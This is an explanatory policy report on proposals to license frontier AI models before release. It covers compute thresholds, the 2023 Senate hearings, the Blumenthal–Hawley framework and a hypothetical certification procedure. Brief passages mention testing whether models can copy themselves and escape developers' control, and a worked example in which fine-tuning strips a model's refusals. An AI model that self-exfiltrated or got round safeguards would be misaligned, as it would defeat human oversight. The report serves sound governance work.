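# Proposals to license frontier AI models before release, and why none was enacted

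## What is a license, and what other controls could a government use?

Under a licensing system for frontier AI models, a company would need a government's permission before training or releasing one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, supported licensing requirements in testimony to the US Senate. In September of that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, put licenses at the center of a framework for AI legislation. As of December 2026, no Western legislature appears to have enacted a licensing requirement for frontier models.

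US officials could not easily build a full licensing regime from their existing powers. LawAI's 2024 legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, but none requires that a developer's safety practices be adequate to the risks, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group ARI.

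### Which models would the rules cover?

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) popularized the phrase "frontier model." Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and that users can adapt to many tasks. The definition uses "could" because many of the proposed precautions would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. It excludes narrow systems, even hazardous ones such as a drug-discovery program that researchers had repurposed to find toxic molecules. The paper argues that those systems need more targeted rules.

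Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for a federal approval scheme, drops the reference to danger and counts any generally capable model near the state of the art as a frontier model. Most people now use the term in this looser sense. A law still needs a test for whether it covers a particular model, and legislators have mostly used computing power.

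A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just below the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more. President Trump later revoked the order.

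Compute thresholds are convenient because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can apply the threshold without first deciding what makes a model dangerous. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that both the executive order and the European Union's AI Act use such thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats training compute as an initial filter. The alternative metrics it lists include capability tests, risk estimates and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms.

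A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. *Certified Safe* notes that a model with 7 billion parameters from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. In 2024 the paper could still rely on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to filter out all but the most capable models, but two years later that no longer held. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A licensing law that relied on the 10²⁶ figure alone would have missed those models.

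A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as whether it can help a non-expert make a biological weapon or how well it scores on a public test. One draft bill used a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. This kind of threshold is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to administer. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, observe that machine-learning research has no agreed way to quantify something like catastrophic risk. They add that a model's abilities can grow after release, when users find better prompts or connect it to other software, so a regulator might clear a model that later crosses the threshold. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule that applies before training has to rely on planned compute or on forecasts.

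Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it, along with other measurements, to set themselves voluntary limits. Unlike a raw operation count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

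### What makes a permission a license?

A license differs from other controls in that the activity is unlawful until the government permits it, and the applicant has to show that it deserves permission. Guha and colleagues write that a license authorizes something "otherwise legally prohibited". Under what *Certified Safe* calls approval regulation, a firm may not market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety, so the product stays off the market if the experiments are inconclusive.

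Proposals differ over which activity needs a license. A deployment license governs release. In the version Anderljung and colleagues describe, a developer would need one before making a new frontier model widely available, and would keep it only while complying with safety standards. A development license governs the earlier stage of training. They argue for it on the grounds that, before any release, thieves can steal a finished model from the developer's computers and staff and paid testers already use it. The company may also never release the model, and instead use it in-house to produce things it can sell. However, a development license would have officials supervising research, and Anderljung and colleagues also warn against burdening new entrants.

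Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses OpenAI and its partner Microsoft to show how the stages could fit together. Microsoft would hold a license for the data center. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model there, and then for a deployment license to offer it to customers. Smith also describes a simpler arrangement with a single license before release, which the regulator would refuse if the developer had trained the model insecurely. That would give developers a reason to take care during training, but it would not help if someone had already stolen the model.

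A government can also license the company instead of the model. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant technology platforms, including some that offer generative AI, to obtain a license to operate. A company license need not involve examining each new model. Similarly, a licensed bank may launch new types of accounts as long as it follows the rules, which the regulator enforces mainly by threatening to revoke the license.

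### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Advocates of licensing point to industries where firms already need government permission. Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing as examples. *Certified Safe* models its scheme mainly on aircraft certification. In the United States, three agencies give such permission for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its power over new drugs after a liquid medicine that its maker had never tested for toxicity killed more than 100 people in 1937. Congress responded the next year by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Today a firm runs laboratory studies and then clinical trials involving thousands of patients, after which FDA reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide on its application.

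The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new aircraft model in a process called type certification. The manufacturer and the agency agree on ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer runs them on prototypes. Once the FAA has verified the results, the manufacturer may build and sell aircraft of that design.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the construction and operation of commercial reactors and the possession of nuclear materials. Its licensing procedure is unusual in that members of the public can submit comments and take part in hearings.

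Licensing systems in other industries resemble different kinds of AI license. Drug approval is closest to a deployment license, because the company develops the product first and needs the decisive permission before selling it. Reactor licensing is closer to a development license, because the operator needs permission before building anything. Aviation has some of both, because even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly and is restricted in how it may do so.

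### Controls short of a license

Registration requires a developer to file information with the government, usually before the activity begins. Guha and colleagues compare it to ticking a box, because officials learn who is doing what but do not judge the merits of the application. Some procedures called registration are in substance licenses. American pesticide makers must "register" their products, for example, but the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates each one and can reject it.

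A notification rule is narrower still. It requires a developer to tell the government about a particular event, such as a planned training run or release, and may require it to wait a fixed number of days before going ahead. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish information, such as its safety plan or test results. The state laws on frontier models rely heavily on disclosure. The regulator has little to do at first, although somebody still has to check that the published statements are true.

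In a mandatory audit, an examiner compares the developer's practices with a standard, so the audit's usefulness depends heavily on whether that standard exists. New York City required audits for bias in hiring software and twice delayed enforcement while employers and others asked what an audit had to contain. Under mandatory testing without a veto, the developer must let government evaluators examine the model itself, but the evaluators can only report what they find. Under voluntary pre-release testing, evaluators can examine the model only if the developer consents.

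A blocking power lets a government forbid or halt a particular release that would otherwise be lawful. Liability applies only after something has gone wrong and an injured person sues. American AI companies already face some risk of negligence claims. According to Smith, the case for licensing rests partly on the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to remedy afterwards.

### Day 60

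Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and promptly files, publishes or hands over whatever the law requires, but the regulator has not responded by day 60. The table shows each regime in a simple form, though actual statutes often combine several.

| Regime | Is release lawful on day 60? | Who must act next? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment license | No | The regulator, by deciding | The developer: that the model meets the safety standards |
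| Deployment license with a 60-day limit for refusals | Yes, once the limit expires | The regulator, if it still objects | The developer had to file evidence of safety; afterwards the regulator must justify a withdrawal |
| Company license | Yes, if the company holds one and keeps to its terms | The developer, by releasing | The company showed its fitness earlier; the regulator must now prove a breach |
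| Registration | Yes | The developer, by releasing | The developer: that its filing is complete and accurate |
| Notification with a 30-day wait | Yes, from day 30 | The developer, by releasing | The developer: that it gave notice and waited |
| Disclosure | Yes | The developer, by releasing | The enforcing authority: that a required statement is missing or false |
| Mandatory audit before release | Yes, if the auditor has reported | The auditor, if the report is outstanding | The developer: that the audit took place and its records are sound |
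| Mandatory testing without a veto | Yes, if the evaluators have had the access the law requires | The developer, by releasing | The developer: that it gave access; nobody has to prove the model safe |
| Blocking power | Yes | The regulator, if it wants to stop the release | The regulator: that the legal grounds for a block exist |
| Liability | Yes | Nobody until harm occurs, then the injured person | The injured person: in a negligence case, that the developer's carelessness caused the harm |

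A development license would have applied earlier, because a developer would have broken the law by starting to train a model without one. The rest of the statute would then determine whether the developer could release the finished model.

The 60-day limit has a precedent in the 1938 US drug act, which gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an application. A slow or overworked agency could therefore let a drug through without deciding that it was safe. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness. An AI bill that its sponsors describe as licensing could contain the same kind of deadline, so a reader would have to check for one to know whether a model could be released without a decision that it was safe.

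The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it was when Smith wrote that the science of evaluating AI was still in its infancy. If tests on a model show some worrying behavior but settle nothing, the developer cannot release it under a strict deployment license, because the developer has not made its case. Under a blocking power, the developer can release it because the regulator has not made its case. A backlog caused by a staff shortage delays every product in the queue at a licensing agency, but delays none at an agency with only a blocking power.

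*Certified Safe* plays down this contrast. It argues that any regulator able to order a recall would in practice control releases as well, and would be "an approval regulator in all but name". This is partly right, because a company that expects a recall has good reason to ask first, and a recall power can be forceful, as the FAA showed when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024. But a recall only works if the product can be retrieved. In 1937 FDA inspectors retrieved the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted the files on several websites within a week, and no agency could have collected the copies. If anyone can download a model, the regulator needs to act before release. A power to block releases helps only if the regulator learns of the plan in time and can meet its burden of proof quickly.

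Developers may also wait for government approval when no licensing law requires it, which commentators call de facto licensing. ARI used the term for the events of June 2026, when the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked for a temporary delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also used it for the framework for testing new models that the administration reportedly completed that August, calling the framework voluntary "in name only".

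## What licensing proposals came out of the 2023 Senate hearings?

The best-known American licensing proposals took shape at three hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held between May and September 2023. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. At the first hearing, on May 16, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, several senators said that Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

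### Altman's agency, tests and audits

In his opening statement, Sam Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman proposed a three-part plan, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Safety standards would include specific tests that a model had to pass before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met those standards.

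Altman described to Kennedy a license that a model would need to pass tests to get before deployment. But his opening statement had covered both "development and release," and when Hawley asked about a six-month pause in development, Altman replied that what mattered was the standards a model needs to pass "before training." Since the model would not exist yet at that stage, an agency would have had to examine something else, such as the developer's security or the results from its previous model. No senator asked Altman to choose between the two versions.

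Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any such law would need a section defining what it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he preferred capability thresholds because they would be more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

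The manipulation test might have covered products already on sale. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, cited an unpublished paper in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Yet Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do at the time. Anyone drafting a bill from his testimony would have had to drop either the manipulation test or the exemption for current models.

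Altman also wanted to exempt startups, open-source developers and independent researchers from licensing, though he thought they would still need to follow some rules. He warned that creating an agency might slow American companies enough for China to get ahead, and might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller firm could not. By May 2025 he was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down," a reversal from his earlier testimony (Fortune, 2025).

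### Review by number of users, or rules for particular uses

Marcus agreed with Altman about an agency and a license, but he wanted the scale of a release to trigger review. A company would need a safety review like the FDA's before introducing a product to about 100 million people. The developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would examine it. A company could still release a system to a million or 10 million people first, which might reveal problems.

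Counting users is simpler than measuring capabilities, and it works well for the harms Marcus talked about most, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, which grow with the size of the audience. It is a poor test of biological weapons risk, since a handful of users could be enough to cause harm, and it would miss a model that a company used only internally.

Marcus also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and to be able to recall them. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that connected language models to the internet and to source code. Someone outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released plugins for ChatGPT, and reviewers looking only at the plugins might not have foreseen it.

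The third witness, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, argued for what IBM called precision regulation. Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects and test it for bias. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so." When he asked about licenses, she said some tools might need them.

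Montgomery reasoned that existing regulators already had authority over AI in their own fields, and that Congress should not delay action on present harms. Under questioning, however, she agreed with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and she told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency.

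Hirono raised a more basic problem with regulating uses. The same chatbot can write a joke for one person and election disinformation for another, and she did not see how rules based on use would separate the two. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance, while a bank that uses AI to decide on loans has one known use to assess. This is a reason to regulate the general-purpose model itself as well.

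### What the senators made of it

Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, compared AI to nuclear power. Graham wanted an agency that could issue and revoke AI licenses, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. Welch also recalled that Congress had set up commissions to regulate the railroads and Wall Street. Taken literally, the nuclear comparison implied a development license, while Marcus's comparison with the FDA implied a deployment license. Kennedy called the FDA-style review a good specific answer but said he was not sure he agreed with it.

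Other senators doubted that licensing would work or that Congress would regulate AI well. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating too eagerly. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that could regulate such a vast technology. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He counted the FDA among the agencies with more failures than successes.

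Hawley objected that industries usually end up controlling their regulators. He proposed that Congress instead create a federal right of action, which would let anyone harmed by AI sue the company. Altman thought people could already sue his company under other laws. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for instance over misinformation that a foreign actor generates in bulk.

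### Microsoft's blueprint

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, published *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint that made licensing part of a wider plan. It divided the industry into applications, models and the data centers that run them. Existing laws and regulators would deal mainly with applications. A new agency would license the most capable models, and the operators of the data centers that trained and ran them would need licenses too. Model developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks and test before release.

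Microsoft's blueprint also called for licensing the operators of the very large data centers used to train frontier models, which Altman had not proposed. Data centers of that size are harder to hide than software, so licensing their operators would give the regulator a second place to check. Microsoft proposed that operators should know who their customers were, much as banks must. It also wanted "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, so that people could slow them down or switch them off. Microsoft would itself have needed licenses as both a model developer and a data center operator.

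### Tests, licenses and recalls

The second hearing took place on July 25, four days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he had concluded that some kind of regulatory agency was necessary. In the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), three witnesses agreed about the danger but recommended different remedies.

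Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for mandatory tests rather than a license. His company had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably, and Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two or three years models would supply all of it. He therefore wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, including tests by third parties and national security experts in the government.

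Amodei warned that the tests were immature. He said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, and that regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp. He asked Congress to fund research on measurement, including at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to let the tests change as people learned more. He also wanted a way to recall or modify a model that had passed and later proved dangerous. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency should run the system, as long as the system was in place by about 2025 or 2026.

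Amodei's recommendation was close to a deployment license, because somebody would have to accept a model's test results before the developer could release it. He described the ideal outcome as "basically prior restraint," a legal term for stopping something before it happens. But he did not say who would decide that a model had passed, or whether a developer could go ahead if the results were unclear, so a legislator could have turned his recommendation into full approval regulation or into a testing requirement that gave officials little power to refuse.

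Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who had helped develop the methods behind modern AI, proposed licensing developers. The licensed "people and organizations" would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and would have to allow independent audits. The government would also have a separate power to restrict systems whose risk was unacceptable.

Bengio did not expect licensing to be enough. He estimated at the hearing, without explaining the figure, that the right regulation and liability rules might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely to appear, but he expected bad actors to ignore the rules. He wanted several highly secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to work on defenses against AI systems that had escaped control.

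Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, but he spent more time on recalls. He proposed that if a system broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons or by defaming real people, its developer would have to take it off the market until the developer could show that this would never happen again.

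Russell thought recalls could partly make up for the government's lack of money. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into startups pursuing AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and he did not believe any agency could match that. The threat of a recall would force the companies to spend their own money on understanding their systems, because a firm that could not fix its product might go out of business. Blumenthal liked the idea but remembered from his years as attorney general that many consumers did nothing when a product was recalled.

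Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then recall them. Bengio suggested that the government could stop companies from releasing more of the largest such models. He asked for an official definition of a dangerous system, regularly updated by the government, and for careful evaluation of each such model before release. Amodei thought small and medium-sized open models were acceptable and that the risks of those released so far were fairly limited, but he was very concerned about the larger ones to come. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about the spread of its LLaMA model.

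### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators announced their framework for an AI law on September 8, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023). Senator Blumenthal's office published the text, which is about 500 words long and has five headings, the first of which covers licensing.

Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators thus combined Altman's concern about powerful models with IBM's concern about risky uses. To hold a license, a developer would have to supply information about its models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

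The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators suggested considering whether state attorneys general should share its powers. It would also report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, including on employment. To address Hawley's worry about regulatory capture, the senators proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff and a second route of enforcement through the courts.

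That second route was the right to sue that Hawley had proposed in May. Both the oversight body and private individuals could take action when an AI system breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. Congress would make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It would also directly prohibit some harms already appearing, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated images of child abuse.

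The national security section called for export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on transferring advanced models and the hardware they require to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries responsible for gross human rights violations.

The transparency rules would require developers to give users and business customers essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

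The last heading covered consumers and children. Under it, people would have control over how AI systems used their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits. It also required "safety brakes," a term whose meaning had changed since Microsoft's blueprint. In July, Blumenthal had used it to mean the ability to terminate an AI system. In the framework, it included telling people when AI was making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. The framework did not require developers to be able to shut down a frontier model.

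### What the framework left open

The "licensing regime" in the framework's first heading is closest to a license for companies, not individual models. Companies would seek licenses, which would require them to maintain certain programs. A developer would have to test its models, but the framework does not require the models to pass or the oversight body to see the results before release. Nothing in the text would have stopped a licensed developer from releasing a new model without approval.

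Early readers described the plan differently. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* welcomed licenses for models like GPT-4 and read the text as requiring developers to apply for one. The law firm Crowell & Moring described a body that would oversee companies that *use* AI, a far larger group. The director of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had told a House committee in June that a new agency might be needed to license AI software. CSET observed that the government would first have to define the key elements of such a system.

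The most obvious gap was the lack of a clear threshold. The only example given of a general-purpose model that would need a license was GPT-4, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it took to train, so a competitor could not have used that figure to tell whether its own model was comparable. It was also unclear whether GPT-4 represented a fixed level of ability or the most advanced models of the day. With a fixed level, more developers would need licenses every year as training became cheaper. If only the most advanced models were covered, the number might stay small, but the oversight body would have to keep updating the threshold.

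The framework also contains no safety standard. Altman had proposed required scores on specific tests, and Marcus had proposed weighing benefits against harms, but the senators adopted neither idea. They would have required developers to have a risk-management program without saying how much risk was too much, which would have left that decision to the oversight body or a later bill.

The text does not cover open-weight models, even though the senators had discussed them at length in July. A developer such as Meta would presumably have needed a license for a model comparable to GPT-4, but it is unclear whether it could then have posted the files online, or whether someone who downloaded and modified them would also have needed a license. A strict ban on transferring advanced models to China, under the export limits, could have unintentionally stopped American companies from publishing them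 anywhere, because anyone in China can download a file from a public website.

### The September hearing

The subcommittee met again on September 12 to discuss the framework. Miller's *Transcript* (2023) lists the witnesses as Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith endorsed the framework, including its proposal to require licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, overseen by an independent agency. His endorsement was consistent with Microsoft's blueprint, though the framework did not include a license for data centers.

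Dally was more reserved about licensing. He dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and said existing laws already governed many uses of AI. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing or certification, a position closer to IBM's than to Microsoft's. He also doubted that any one country could control the technology, since developers around the world could build models and move them across borders.

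Hartzog, by contrast, warned Congress that transparency rules, audits and certification were half measures if lawmakers relied on them alone, because companies could check the boxes without changing how they did business. He wanted the law to impose a duty of loyalty to the people whose data companies use, and to ban some practices outright. His warning applied to the framework's licensing conditions, because a company could maintain all four required programs and still release a dangerous model.

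Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. He and Hawley later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is more specific about testing. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* describes a requirement that developers submit advanced systems for tests of weaponization and loss of control before deployment, with penalties for those that do not comply.

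## How would a license be applied for, tested and granted?

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework listed the programs a licensed developer would have to maintain, but did not explain how developers would apply, who would test their models or what would count as passing. Three policy papers from 2023 and 2024 gave more detail. Anderljung and colleagues explained what a licensing system would need, and *Certified Safe* set out a step-by-step procedure. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, examined what regulators could copy from the FDA.

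### Standards, information and enforcement

Anderljung and colleagues based their proposal on three problems. A developer may not know everything its model can do, because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow and users discover others after release. Safeguards are unreliable, because users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread, because developers publish them, competitors reproduce them (often within a year or two) and thieves may steal them. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

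"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argues that regulators would need safety standards, information about what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Officials would need the standards to judge applications, and the information to know which companies should have applied and whether the standards still suited the technology. Without enforcement, the standards would depend on voluntary compliance, which the paper considers unlikely to be enough.

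A regulator can enforce standards with fines, but it imposes them after a breach, when the model may already have spread. A license allows it to act earlier. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for the riskiest activities, and they thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also sketched how a risk assessment could determine whether and how a developer released a model:

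| Result of the assessment | Example from 2023 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on who may receive the model's files, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
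| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

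They also considered licensing development, largely because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. They cited as a precedent the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the US government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

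### An application to train a model

*Certified Safe* describes a procedure run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration. It has five phases, and a developer needs the agency's approval to move from one to the next. An invented example shows how it would work. A company called Larkfield plans a model called Kestrel, with 1.5 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, training would take 6 × 1.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. (All the figures for Kestrel are invented too.)

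In the first phase, Larkfield talks informally with the agency about which features it could show to be safe, then reports how much computation it plans to use. Kestrel exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it needs certification. The agency could also require certification for a model slightly below the threshold or one with an unusual design. Kaplan disclosed that some frontier models now fall below the threshold, so the agency would need that discretion today.

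Next, Larkfield applies for permission to train. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts reviews the application, which has five parts. The first describes Kestrel's design, its training data and how Larkfield plans to offer it. The second is a training schedule, including the exact amount of computation. The third forecasts how well Kestrel will score on tests at several checkpoints during training. The fourth covers safety measures during training, and the fifth covers the security of every site that will hold the model.

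The agency would examine the forecasts most closely, because they determine how much protection the model needs during training. Larkfield has a reason to make them accurate, since it would pay for unnecessary security if they were too high and the board might stop the training run if they were too low.

Suppose Larkfield forecasts that Kestrel will score 50 percent, give or take 5 points, on a test of laboratory troubleshooting at the first checkpoint, a third of the way through training, and 65 percent at the end. Kestrel scores 63 percent at the checkpoint, and Larkfield has to raise its forecast of the final score to 85 percent. The board decides that it would not have authorized the training run if it had seen the new forecast, so it pauses the run for three weeks while Larkfield moves Kestrel to a more secure data center.

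The checkpoints work less well for abilities that appear suddenly. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its suggested forecasting methods may not predict them. An inspector could see that Kestrel was ahead of schedule on the chosen tests and still miss a dangerous ability that those tests didn't measure.

### Test results and the safety argument

While Kestrel trains, the agency and Larkfield write two documents. The agency leads on the certification basis, which is a list of requirements, and Larkfield leads on a plan for experiments to show that Kestrel meets each one. Because they agree on most of this before the final results are in, Larkfield cannot easily run many tests and present only the favorable ones.

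Aviation officials can write exact requirements. For instance, once a twin-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent for the rest of its takeoff path. For the Airbus A380, the FAA added 32 special conditions to its standard list. *Certified Safe* does not propose an equivalent list for AI. It counts writing one, and finding tests to match, among the hardest unsolved parts of its scheme, and suggests that early versions could rely more on broad principles.

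One of Kestrel's requirements concerns biological weapons. When people without biology training attempt simulated steps toward making a pathogen, those using Kestrel must not outperform those using only a search engine by more than 5 percentage points. Larkfield runs the experiment. The agency, which has full access to the model's inner workings, observes some of the company's tests and repeats a sample of them without telling Larkfield which ones. The testers must try to bring out the model's worst behavior, using any method available to its future users.

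The search-engine group completes 29 percent of the steps, and the group using Kestrel with its normal safeguards completes 31 percent. However, Larkfield also plans to let customers fine-tune Kestrel, which means training it further on their own data. The testers find that a little fine-tuning stops the model from refusing dangerous requests, and the share of steps completed with Kestrel rises to 52 percent.

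Larkfield then has to combine the results into an argument that Kestrel is safe enough to release. *Certified Safe* suggests laying out the argument as a tree diagram, a method engineers already use for aircraft and railways. The main claim goes at the top, for example that Kestrel gives novices no significant help with biological weapons. Narrower claims go below it, one for each way someone might misuse the model, and the evidence for each goes at the bottom. Larkfield has good evidence for its claim about the website, but its claim about fine-tuning fails.

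The board can ask for more evidence or decide that Kestrel does not meet the requirement. Larkfield could then alter the model, but it would have to repeat many of the tests. Instead, it drops its plan to let customers fine-tune the model. The board approves Kestrel for use on the company's website and by software developers who connect to it over the internet, on condition that Larkfield monitors for misuse. Any other deployment is illegal.

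### Changes and suspension

The agency relies on periodic tests, reports of harmful incidents and inspections rather than requiring regular renewal of Kestrel's certificate. Two months after release, Larkfield learns of a prompt that defeats the safeguards and fine-tunes the model to fix the problem. It has to notify the agency and may have to repeat some tests, but it can keep Kestrel in service meanwhile. Later, Larkfield wants to let customers connect Kestrel to laboratory robots. The existing approval does not cover that, so Larkfield has to apply again.

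The following spring, inspectors discover that Larkfield has turned off misuse monitoring for its largest customers to save money. Under *Certified Safe*, the agency could fine the company, suspend its certificate or revoke it. The agency suspends the certificate until Larkfield turns the monitoring back on. Kestrel runs only on computers that Larkfield controls, so the company can cut off every user the same day.

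### What the FDA's methods would add

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA oversees its riskiest class of medical devices, including software. The FDA starts advising developers early and agrees with them in advance on what a trial must measure. In one of the institute's hypothetical examples, the developer of a program that guides a robotic arm to take blood runs trials with 50 patients at each of 15 facilities, aiming for 98 percent accuracy. After approval, the FDA examines 1 percent of the patient data every six months and interviews patients and staff at a randomly chosen facility. An AI regulator that worked this way would routinely study how people were using a model, and might have caught Larkfield's missing safeguard sooner.

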